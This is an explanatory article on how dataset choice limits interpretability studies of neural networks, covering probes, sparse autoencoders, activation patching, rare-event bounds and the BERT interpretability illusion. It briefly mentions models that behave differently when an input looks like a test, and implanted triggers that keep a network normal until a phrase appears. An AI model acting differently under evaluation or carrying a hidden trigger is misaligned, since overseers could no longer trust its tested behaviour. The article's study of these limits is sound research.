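# Dataset Bias and the Limits of Studying Neural Network Internals on Real Data

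## How researchers study what happens inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that an automatic training process has adjusted, so nobody writes down what its individual parts are for. Researchers usually try to find out afterwards by running a fixed collection of real inputs through the network and recording how the parts respond. The answer can depend on the collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used two collections to study the same neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, without changing the network. The sentences that activated the neuron most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs in a set of questions from the website Quora, but reports of events that opened with a date in a set of sentences from Wikipedia.

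Interpretability is the general name for describing a system's computations in terms people can understand. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) call the study of internal structure "inner" interpretability. The more common term today is mechanistic interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this also requires a causal test, in which researchers change something inside the network and observe the effect on its output.

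### From an input to activations

A network computes only with numbers. A photograph is already a grid of numbers. Software converts text into numbers by cutting it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looking up a fixed list of numbers for each. The numbers then pass through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and a function that turns negative sums into zero. If it receives 3 and 4, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so it outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so it outputs 0. An activation is the number that a part of the network produces for a given input, so this neuron's activations for the two inputs are 2 and 0.

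A network's weights are fixed after training, and anyone with the file can read them without running the network. Activations are computed from an input, so every study of activations begins with a choice of data, even if the paper doesn't discuss that choice.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer updates the list by adding the output of its attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and the output of a block of neurons that works on each token separately. Because layers only add to the list, it always equals the starting numbers plus everything that earlier parts have contributed. As Barez and colleagues explain, this lets researchers split a computation into contributions from single parts.

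A unit is a single neuron or channel whose activation researchers study. In an image network, a channel is a small detector that the network applies at every position in the picture, so it produces a grid of activations. A direction is a weighted combination of units, treated as one quantity. If three units have activations 2, 5 and 1, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. A single unit is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the second unit here is the direction (0, 1, 0), with the value 5.

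A feature is a property of inputs that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curved edge here". Barez and colleagues instead call the property a concept and use "feature" for the corresponding structure in the activations. They also stress that a network may represent properties that people have no word for. Many methods assume that each feature has its own direction in the activations, and that a larger value along that direction means more of the feature. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, as an approximation that holds in some settings, since some features seem to need more complicated shapes than a straight line.

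### Why one unit may respond to unrelated things

Features often do not have their own units, and a unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. This happens partly because nothing ties features to units in some parts of a network. In the residual stream, for example, no operation singles out one coordinate of the list, so a feature can lie along any direction. Inside a block of neurons, individual neurons have some special status because the simple function acts on each one separately.

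The best-known further explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units. For example, a network with two units could represent three features, with A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (0.7, 0.7). An input that contains only A gives the first unit an activation of 1, and an input that contains only C gives it 0.7. The first unit therefore responds to both features, even if A is Portuguese and C is tax law. This creates ambiguity, because an activation of 0.7 could also come from a weak case of A. The ambiguity matters little if most features are absent from most inputs and rarely occur together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic units can also arise in networks that have enough units to give each feature its own.

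Whatever the cause, this matters to anyone who infers what a unit does from the data that activates it. If a dataset contains plenty of Portuguese but no tax law, the first unit in this small network will appear to detect only Portuguese, because the recorded activations won't show that it also responds to tax law.

### From activations to a claim

The simplest way to get from numbers to a statement about what a unit does is to sort. A researcher runs the dataset through the network, ranks the inputs by the unit's activation and reads the ones at the top, often ten or so, for something they share. These are the unit's top-activating examples. For a direction the procedure is the same, with the weighted sum in place of the single activation. If a unit gives 0.9 and 0.8 to two questions about songs and about 0.1 to everything else, "songs" is the natural label. The dataset enters as the list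 of candidates. Some input comes first in any ranking, including a ranking from which the inputs that would drive the unit highest are missing. (The alternative is feature synthesis, which means constructing inputs that produce a chosen activation or output instead of looking for them in a dataset.)

After sorting, someone still has to read the examples and name the unit. With a concept-labelled dataset, in which people have annotated the inputs with concepts such as "dog" or "sky", researchers can choose the name by counting. In network dissection, they measure the area where a unit is active and a given label applies, then divide it by the total area that either one covers. If a unit is active on 60 patches of an image, 80 patches carry the label "dog" and 40 patches are in both groups, the score is 40 out of 100, or 0.4. The label with the highest score becomes the unit's name. Other methods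 use the labels to find a direction in activation space, by comparing activations on inputs that have the concept with activations on inputs that lack it. The results depend on both the images and the set of labels. A unit that responds to wolves may be named a "dog" unit if nobody labelled wolves. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) see this as a basic limit of starting from human concepts, because if the model relies on something that people do not know about, there is no label with which to find it.

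Researchers can also start with a property rather than a unit, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict it from the network's activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a cut-off. A common measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if a probe gives two positive sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative sentences scores of 0.6 and 0.1, the positive sentence scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

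The probe learns from its own labelled dataset, which usually differs from the network's training data. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that the effects of this second dataset's size and composition had received little study. If the positive sentences in the dataset also happen to be longer, a probe meant to detect tone can score well by detecting length instead. Even a probe that does detect tone shows only that the activations contain this information, not that later layers use it.

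A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model, trained without labels to rebuild a network's activations from a few active elements of a large dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more elements than there are units. Each element, called a latent, has a direction in activation space. For each input, an encoder computes how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions, weighted by those strengths. Training minimises the sum of the squared reconstruction error and a penalty proportional to the total strength of the active latents. The directions are normally kept at length 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty merely by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

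Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two latents can rebuild the activations exactly with strengths 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can do it alone with a strength of 5. The penalty is lower for the second solution, so the input ends up with one active latent instead of two. Researchers hope that such a latent corresponds to a single feature even where the units are polysemantic.

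Training averages over a large body of text or images. If activations like (3, 4) appear often in it, training favors a dictionary with the direction (0.6, 0.8). If they never appear, nothing in training pushes a latent toward that direction. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that the dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher wants to study. Data also affects how researchers name the latents, since they typically base the names on each latent's top-activating examples. A latent that no input in the dataset activates is called dead, but an input from elsewhere might still activate it.

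The methods so far describe what parts of a network respond to, while circuit analysis tries to explain what they do. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular task. To find one, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) first chooses a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that brings it out and a measure of how well the model performs. It studies single tasks because explaining a language model's behaviour on all its inputs is out of reach. The main tool is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces the activation of one component, lets the rest of the network run as usual and records how much the measure changes. If the model normally scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one, and the lead falls to 0.5 after the replacement, the component's effect on that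 prompt is 2.5. Averaging over the prompts gives its effect on the task.

Data enters these experiments through the prompts and also through the value that replaces a component's activation. Cirillo and colleagues list three common replacements: zero, the component's average activation over a dataset, and its activation on a different input. The choice affects what the experiment measures. If a component's activation is 6 on every prompt in the set, setting it to zero may severely harm the model's performance. Setting it to its average changes nothing, because the average is also 6, so the component is left out of the circuit even if the task depends on it. The same component might have been included if the researcher had averaged over more varied prompts.

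### Distribution, support, shift and bias

A few terms from statistics describe how a dataset can differ from the inputs that a network meets elsewhere. A distribution is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur, in a dataset or in use. Its support is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability at all. Say a company studies its model on customer messages of which 90% are in English and 10% in French, and the model later receives half of each. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution on which somebody trained or tested something and the one on which it is used. Both languages were in the support, so the study had some chance of picking up what the model does with French. A message in German lies outside it, and collecting more messages from the same source would not have helped. (Taken literally, the support of a finite dataset is nothing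 more than the inputs in it. In practice people tend to mean the kinds of input that its source could have supplied.)

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the inputs it should represent. For example, some properties may occur together more often in the dataset than in those inputs. If the dogs in a collection of photographs nearly always stand on grass, a unit that responds to grass will look like a unit that responds to dogs, even though the collection covers both dogs and grass well.

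Studies of a network's internals involve at least three distributions: those of the training data, the dataset used to study the network, and the inputs the network receives in use. Any two of these can differ, so a researcher's description of the network may fail on inputs that the network handles well.

### What the claims are for

Räuker and colleagues give several reasons for studying the inside of a neural network. Testers can search it for flaws that a test set does not reveal. After a failure, engineers want to know why it happened and how to fix the network, and regulators may want to know who is responsible. People may also be able to learn from a network that has become better than them at a task.

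Most of these reasons come from a weakness of testing behaviour alone. A test covers a limited number of inputs, and two networks can give the same answers on all of them even if one uses a method that works on other inputs and the other uses a shortcut that doesn't. Barez and colleagues add that a model may behave differently when an input looks like a test. Knowing how a network reaches its answers might let researchers distinguish such cases before anything goes wrong.

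Above all, people want to predict how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a language model from the AI company Anthropic, describes the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. It adds that the analysis would have to hold on inputs unlike those it came from. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly aims to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar data by studying it on familiar data. Anwar and colleagues turn this idea into a standard for explanations. Someone who knows the explanation of a circuit should be able to say how the model's behaviour will change when the input changes or when a researcher alters the circuit.

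An explanation of a network is faithful if it matches what the network computes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats faithfulness as relative to a distribution, so an explanation can be faithful on one set of prompts and wrong on another. Methods that start from a dataset may therefore produce explanations that don't hold on other data. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, warns that checking an explanation only on the distribution that produced it can create an illusion of understanding.

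How much dataset bias matters depends on the purpose of the study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes describing what a model does on observed inputs, predicting what it will do on new ones, and controlling it by intervention, and recommends that researchers specify the behaviour and input distribution they are explaining. For somebody who only wants to describe how a model handles a fixed archive of documents, the archive can serve as the dataset, and inputs outside it matter little. Bias matters far more to somebody who wants to verify that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Barez and colleagues count this among the main reasons for studying mechanisms, because behavioural tests can confirm that an ability is present but not that it is absent. A search for internal signs of the ability has the same limitation if it consists of running a dataset through the model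 and finding that no unit responds.

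## Choosing a dataset and working out what it can miss

Which dataset suits a study depends on the inputs that its claim is about.

### The usual choices

The most obvious choice is a sample of the network's training data, since the network learned its representations from that data. Google did this for Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders. According to *Making LLMs Explainable*, Google's researchers fed the Gemma 2 language models examples from the models' pretraining set. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) recommends using a dataset whose distribution resembles that of the training data.

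Outsiders often can't follow that advice, because many developers keep their training data secret. Those who have the data can rarely use all of it. Anwar and colleagues point out that merely finding the documents that most activate each neuron would take computing time proportional to that of the original training run. A subset is feasible to process but may omit concepts that the model uses. Anwar and colleagues suggest starting with a small dataset and gradually adding data that seems likely to contain new concepts.

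If researchers can only use a subset of the data, a mixed subset is safer than one from a single source. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, a public collection of many smaller datasets. The prompts that most activated each neuron in the study came from at least two of those datasets, so a pattern they shared was less likely to be a quirk of one source. Mixing is only a partial safeguard, because if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in ordinary prose, for example, its top prompts may still all come from one part of the collection.

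Usage logs record what people send to a system, so they are the closest match for claims about a product already in use. They exist only after release, and they contain private conversations, so few outsiders can study them. Their contents also depend on the product's users and rules at the time. People tend to stop sending requests that a system refuses, so these requests can become rare in the logs even if the network would still respond to them the same way. Past logs are also unlikely to contain new kinds of misuse.

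Concept-labelled datasets let researchers name units by counting, but annotation is slow and few such datasets exist. Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that researchers have chosen among them almost entirely by which images have labels. They compared ADE20k, which has 19,733 images, with Pascal, which has 10,103. Dogs appear in 0.5% of the ADE20k images (about 100) and 12.0% of the Pascal images (about 1,200). When they used each dataset to name the same 123 neurons of an image classifier, 60 neurons got very different names.

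Prompts for a single task give the researcher the most control. To study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can generate thousands of sentences from a template, then change only "key" to "keys". This makes causal experiments much easier to interpret. But the sentences all have the same form, so a component that matters only in sentences of another form will seem to do nothing.

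A language model can also write the dataset. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gave models only the marker that opens a text and had them generate the rest, in most cases about 100 million tokens. This requires no access to the training data, which Meta, for instance, does not disclose for its LLaMA models. The drawback is that text the model considers unlikely is rarely generated. In the output of Google's Gemma 2B, 93% of the vocabulary's tokens appeared somewhere, but only 0.4%, about 1,000 out of 256,000, ever came first. Some of this is harmless, since many tokens are word endings and would rarely open a text. But models in use also have to read text they would hardly ever write, such as badly misspelt questions. Sparse autoencoders trained on model-written text have had mixed results compared with those trained on web text.

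Every dataset on this list leaves something out, and none is best for every claim. Some kinds of input may be too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, and others may be missing from the source entirely. Even a source that contains every kind may contain them in proportions that make it hard to tell which feature a unit responds to. A larger sample helps with some of these gaps but not others, so they need separate treatment.

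### Rare inputs

If a researcher runs n random, independent inputs through a network and never sees a particular behaviour, such as a "song" neuron activating on a sentence unrelated to songs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs on at most about 3/n of inputs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To derive it, suppose the behaviour occurs on a share p of inputs. The probability that it occurs on none of n independent inputs is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the rate at which the researcher would still see nothing one time in twenty. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about −ln 0.05, or roughly 3.

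Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. If some behaviour occurred in none of them, the rule of three would bound its rate at 3/624,712, or 4.8 per million. For a service that receives ten million inputs a day, that allows up to about 48 occurrences a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take 30 million sentences without an occurrence.

The rule assumes that the inputs are independent random draws from the distribution that the claim is about, and that the researcher would recognise the behaviour if it occurred. Real datasets often violate the first assumption. The BERT sentences combine four collections, so the bound of 4.8 per million applies to that mixture. Passages from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset make up 9% of it. For those passages alone, n is 58,645 and the bound is 51 per million.

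Sentences from the same document are not independent either. If all 624,712 sentences had come from 6,000 documents, and the behaviour depended on the document (on its language, for instance), the effective sample size would be 6,000. The bound would then be 500 per million, about a hundred times weaker than the one calculated from the number of sentences.

The rule also covers only one behaviour, which the researcher must name before looking. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, discusses a New Zealand health report that distinguished 75 types of cancer. The 58 new cases in a year among Māori women and girls under 30 belonged to only 37 of these types. If a researcher chooses one type beforehand and it is absent from the 58 cases, the upper bound on its share of cases is about 5%. The simplest way to cover all the absent types at once is to divide the 5% chance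 of error among the 75 types. The 3 in the formula then becomes ln(75/0.05), or 7.3, and the bound rises to about 13%.

Someone searching a dataset for anything odd doesn't even have a list of 75 possibilities. For this situation, Painsky derives a bound on how common each unseen kind could be, and the bound does not grow with the number of possible kinds. With 624,712 independent samples, it is about 22 per million for every unseen kind simultaneously, compared with 4.8 per million for a single kind named in advance.

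Bounding the probability of each unseen kind doesn't determine their total probability, which is called the missing mass. This is also the chance that the next input will be of a kind that the sample lacks. I. J. Good and Alan Turing, while working on German ciphers in the Second World War, estimated it by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample by n.

Suppose a researcher sorts 10,000 user messages by topic and finds 300 topics that occur only once. The estimated missing mass is 300/10,000, or 3%, so about three in every hundred further messages will be on a topic missing from the dataset. For any one missing topic named beforehand, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% of messages. Both figures can hold because many rare topics can add up to 3%. At ten million messages a day, 3% would be 300,000 messages on topics that the researcher has never seen.

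To see why the estimate makes sense, one can remove each message from the dataset in turn and check whether its topic still appears among the rest. For 300 of the 10,000 messages, it doesn't. This measures what a sample of 9,999 would miss, so the estimate is a little too high on average. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that the excess is below 1/n, and that no method can estimate the missing mass with small relative error for every distribution. This matters when the estimate is very small. If no topic occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, even if the sample lacks a topic that comes up once in 100,000 messages. The absolute error is tiny, but the estimate misses that topic entirely, which matters to anyone interested in it.

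Good and Turing's estimate assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution and that each belongs to exactly one kind. It assumes nothing about how common each kind is. The missing mass of a particular sample can differ from the average over samples of the same size. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound for any distribution: with n inputs, the chance that the missing mass exceeds this average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). With 10,000 messages, the chance of exceeding it by two percentage points or more is below 2%.

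The estimate depends heavily on how the researcher chooses to sort messages into kinds. If they sort by exact wording, nearly all messages are unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only kinds are "question" and "other", the estimate is probably zero. For interpretability, the most useful sorting would be by the features the network represents, but those are what the researcher is trying to discover.

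Inputs also usually have more than one feature. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that the same division then estimates the average number of new features in the next input, which can be more than one. If 500 features each appear in just one of 10,000 images, the next image should have 0.05 new features on average. With an average of five features per image, the paper's result puts the typical error at most at about 0.03. This result assumes that features occur independently, so that planes, for example, are no more common in images with sky than in images without it.

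### Inputs outside the support

The rule of three and the missing mass describe only the source the sample came from. A large collection of English messages may have a very small missing mass and still contain no evidence about what the model does with German.

A small example shows why more samples from the same source don't help. Networks A and B each have one unit, which takes two numbers as input. The unit's weights are 1 and 0 in network A, and 1 and 5 in network B. Both units turn negative sums into zero. The second number is 0 in every input from the source, so the two units always have the same activation on those inputs. For example, both have an activation of 2 on (2, 0). On (2, 1), the activation is 2 in network A and 7 in network B.

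A million more inputs from the source would not help the researcher tell the two networks apart, because both would produce the same activations. Any method that works only from the recorded activations must give the same description of both networks, so any prediction it makes for (2, 1) is wrong for at least one of them. The researcher would also have no warning of this, since the unit is active on many inputs in both networks.

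The weights differ, and anyone can see the 5 in a network this small. In a large network, the counterpart of the second number might be a property that depends on thousands of weights together. Researchers have implanted triggers in real networks, which then behave normally until a particular phrase or pattern appears.

A researcher needs assumptions about the network and the world to say anything about inputs outside the support. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) proves, under such assumptions, that a classifier will be right on some inputs to which the original distribution gives no probability. The proof relies partly on a limit on how fast the network's internal representation changes as the input changes. For example, if an activation can change by at most 5 per unit of distance between inputs, it can differ by at most 0.5 between a sample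 and an input 0.1 away. At a distance of 10, the limit is 50, which rules out very little. The proof also assumes that inputs of different classes lie apart and that inputs of the same class form connected regions. Nobody can check this assumption with the original data, because it partly concerns inputs that the data doesn't contain.

The more practical remedy is to find another source. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on BERT's activations to identify which of their four collections a sentence came from, and it was usually right. More questions from Quora would therefore mostly fall in the region of activation space that Quora questions already occupy, while sentences from novels would fall elsewhere. Researchers can also construct inputs by feature synthesis, which Räuker and colleagues note is not tied to a particular dataset.

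### Features that occur together

Features that occur together can mislead even when a dataset covers each of them well, as with the dogs on grass. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives another example, a neuron that responds to photographs of planes in the sky.

Suppose a unit detects only sky. A researcher with 1,000 images proposes the label "plane", meaning that the unit is active when an image shows a plane and inactive when it doesn't. The table compares these images with a second set that has equal numbers of each kind.

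| Image shows | Researcher's set | Balanced set | Unit active? | Does "plane" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane and sky | 480 | 250 | Yes | Yes |
| Plane only | 20 | 250 | No | No |
| Sky only | 20 | 250 | Yes | No |
| Neither | 480 | 250 | No | Yes |

The label fits 960 of the researcher's 1,000 images, or 96%. The same label for the same unit fits 500 of the 1,000 images in the balanced set, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

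Reading the top-activating examples would probably not expose the mistake. If the top ten were a random selection from the 500 images with sky, all ten would include a plane about two-thirds of the time. The overlap score used in network dissection would also be high, at 0.92, because "plane" and the unit's activity coincide on 480 of the 520 images that have either. "Sky" would get a perfect score of 1, but it could be scored only if someone had labelled the sky in the images.

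A bigger sample from the same source would leave the label's accuracy near 96%, but it would contain more of the images that can distinguish the two labels. Among 100,000 images, about 4,000 would have a plane or sky but not both, and a researcher who thought of sky as an alternative could pick them out and compare. This is the important difference from inputs outside the support, which never appear in a sample of any size. If planes and sky always occur together in the source, the images that would distinguish the two labels are also outside the support, and further sampling won't help.

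### How far an error rate can move

The label's error rate in this example rises from 4% to 50%. In general, how much an error rate can change between two distributions depends on how different they are. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. When the inputs fall into a list of kinds, the distance is half the sum of the differences in probability for each kind. The kinds of image in the table have probabilities 0.48, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.48 in the researcher's set and 0.25 each in the balanced one. Each differs by 0.23, so the total is 0.92 and the distance is 0.46.

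A description of a unit is wrong on some fixed set of inputs, and its error rate is the probability of that set. When the distribution changes, the error rate therefore changes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the plane example, it changes by exactly this maximum, 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46, because "plane" is wrong on precisely the two kinds of image that are more common in the balanced set.

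The bound assumes that the network and the description stay the same and that the description is either right or wrong on each input. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a related bound for classifiers, with an extra term for inputs whose correct answer differs between the two settings. A description of a fixed network doesn't need that term, because the same input always produces the same activation. The survey's distance is twice the one used here, so its bound on the error rate for the balanced images would be 0.04 + 0.92 = 0.96.

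Two collections of real photographs share almost no images, so comparing them image by image would make them look completely different. In practice, a researcher has to group the images into kinds, as in the table, to calculate the distance. The result is valid only if the description's error rate within each kind is the same in both collections. That is true by construction for planes and sky, but it could fail if, for example, one collection's photographs were taken by day and the other's at night.

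The bound is often too pessimistic. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) explains that the bound allows for errors on any set of inputs, while an actual classifier's errors may be far more restricted. The same applies to descriptions of units. If the researcher had proposed "plane or sky", the only errors would be on images with a plane and no sky, whose share rises from 2% to 25%. This change of 0.23 is half of what the bound permits.

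If every kind of input in use also occurs in the dataset, a simple calculation can give a tighter limit. The error rate can grow by no more than the largest factor by which any kind of input becomes more common. In the earlier example, a company's customer messages go from 10% French to 50%, with the rest in English. The total variation distance is 0.4, so that bound allows a description's error rate to rise from 1% in the study to 41%. But French becomes only five times as common and English becomes rarer, so the error rate can't exceed 5%, provided that the French messages are of the same sort as before.

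Neither bound helps if the dataset's distribution and the distribution of inputs in use don't overlap. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, and a description that was always right on the dataset could be wrong on every input in use. If the distributions partly overlap, the total variation bound can still be useful. Suppose 10% of the inputs in use are of a kind that the dataset lacks, and the other 90% follow the dataset's distribution. The distance is then 0.1, so a description with a 4% error rate on the dataset has at most a 14% error rate in use. The researcher can't get the 10% figure from the dataset itself, and needs at least a sample of the inputs in use to estimate it.

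## Naming what a unit responds to

A researcher can name a unit by reading the dataset examples that activate it most, or by calculating which label in a concept-labelled dataset fits it best. Either method can produce a convincing name that changes completely when the researcher switches datasets.

### Reading the top examples

Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons in BERT at random and read the ten sentences from each of four text collections that most activated each neuron. The collections were questions from Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were about songs, while those from the question-answering passages opened with dates. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of other things, such as a document out of a briefcase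 or a business card out of a pocket. Someone who had used only one of the collections would have had no reason to doubt the pattern they found.

To find out how common this was, annotators read many sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a combination of all the neurons with arbitrary weights), or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not which of these three kinds it was. Two people read each set.

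| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

Patterns were about six times as common in the neurons' sets as in the random ones, so activations clearly pick out related sentences. But patterns were just as common for random directions, and nobody would expect an arbitrary mixture of 768 numbers to have a function of its own in the network. Seeing a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron has a function of its own.

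The patterns also changed between datasets. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron on average, whereas a neuron that detected a single thing should have had one.

### Why the pattern depends on the collection

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. Each collection covers a narrow slice of language, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and people sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

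A simplified example shows how the first two work together. Suppose BERT had two neurons instead of 768, and Quora questions about songs had activations near (3, 1), questions about maths near (−2, 2) and questions about relationships near (0, −3). The first neuron is highest for songs, at 3. The random direction (−0.6, 0.8) is highest for maths, at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. In both cases the top examples share a subject, because sentences on the same subject have similar activations and one group scores highest along almost any direction. Suppose also that Wikipedia sentences with dates are near (2, −2) and those with census figures are near (−1, −1). On Wikipedia, the first neuron is highest for dates, although the network hasn't changed.

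Songs are what Bolukbasi and colleagues call a local concept. Sentences about songs lie close together, but there is no direction along which they become steadily more common. A global concept has such a direction, which works from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has one that works only in the region where a single dataset's sentences lie.

To test whether local concepts explained the patterns annotators saw, the researchers compared how similar a direction's top sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of similarities overlapped by an average of 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are tiny, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the effect it accounts for.

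Unusual sentences make the problem worse. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. A researcher who names many neurons this way may be rereading the same few odd sentences. Unusual sentences weren't the only cause, though, because the illusion remained after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of questions. The annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, with one reporting 1.6 per direction and another 0.56.

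Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for global concepts without relying on annotators. They sorted a collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, split the list into five equal parts and counted how often a given token, such as "can", occurred in each. They called it a trend if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. Five counts can come in 120 orders, and two of those are trends, so a trend would appear by chance in 1.7% of cases.

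In the novels, 27.0% of neuron-token pairs had a trend, and in the other collections the figure ranged from 22.7% to 29.6%. Only 1.9% of pairs had a trend in all four. The chance level is 1.7% for a single collection and about one in 13 million for all four. Even if trends were as common as observed but unrelated across collections, only about 0.5% of pairs would have had one in all four. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, mostly for common words such as "can" and "is". But a researcher who found a trend in the novels and assumed that it held in all four collections would have been wrong more than 90% of the time.

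The study has important limits. The counts for the separate collections add up to 25, so 25 is the number of sentence sets, and the average of 2.5 patterns probably comes from fewer than 25 neurons. The researchers examined only the last layer in detail and looked informally at layers 2 and 7. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers that the last layer produces for a marker at the start of the sentence. These numbers resemble coordinates of the residual stream more than the neurons inside a block, which each have their own simple function, so it is perhaps unsurprising that single coordinates did no better than random directions.

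### Comparing units with random directions

An earlier experiment on an image network had the opposite result. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an image classifier, and replaced the units with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. This rotation keeps all the information in the layer, and a network that undoes it afterwards gives exactly the same answers. The random directions matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units did. If concepts lay along most directions, the two sets should have matched about the same number.

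Two differences between the studies may explain this. First, AlexNet applies its simple function to each unit separately, which gives single units a special status that BERT's output coordinates largely lack. Second, annotators in the BERT study could name any pattern they noticed in ten sentences, while Bau and colleagues counted how many different labels from a fixed list matched at least one unit well. The ten top sentences for a random direction can easily have something in common even if the direction matches no single label across a whole dataset.

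How useful a unit's name is depends partly on how well random directions do on the same test. This comparison supports studying single units in AlexNet, but gives no reason to prefer them over random directions in BERT's last layer.

### Counting overlap with labelled images

In network dissection, Bau and colleagues name units by a fixed calculation instead of leaving the choice to the reader. Their dataset, Broden, has 1,197 labels ranging from colours to whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset, and treated the unit as active at those positions. They then scored each label by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the unit is active and the label applies, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. The highest-scoring label becomes the unit's name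 only if its IoU exceeds 0.04.

The 0.5% rule limits how high scores can go, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. Suppose that sky covers 20% of a dataset's total area and a unit is active only on sky. Its active area is 0.5% of the total, so its score for "sky" is at most 0.5/20 = 0.025, and it can't get that name. Rare labels can also miss the cut-off. If horses cover 0.01% of the area, even a unit that is active on every horse can't score above 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If every image has labels of the relevant type, only labels that cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the area can pass. The dataset therefore rules out some names regardless of which network is studied.

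The 0.5% rule also means that every unit counts as active somewhere. If a unit responds to something the dataset lacks, the method still compares its highest activations, however weak, with the labels. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as its dataset. They had people check the names against 15 image patches that activated each unit strongly. Among the units people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the names in the last layer tested, but only 37% in the first, where Broden often had no suitable colour or texture label. Since the raters saw only patches that activated the unit strongly, they couldn't have noticed images that fit a name without activating the unit.

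Labelled images can also define a direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter to how a network recognises zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

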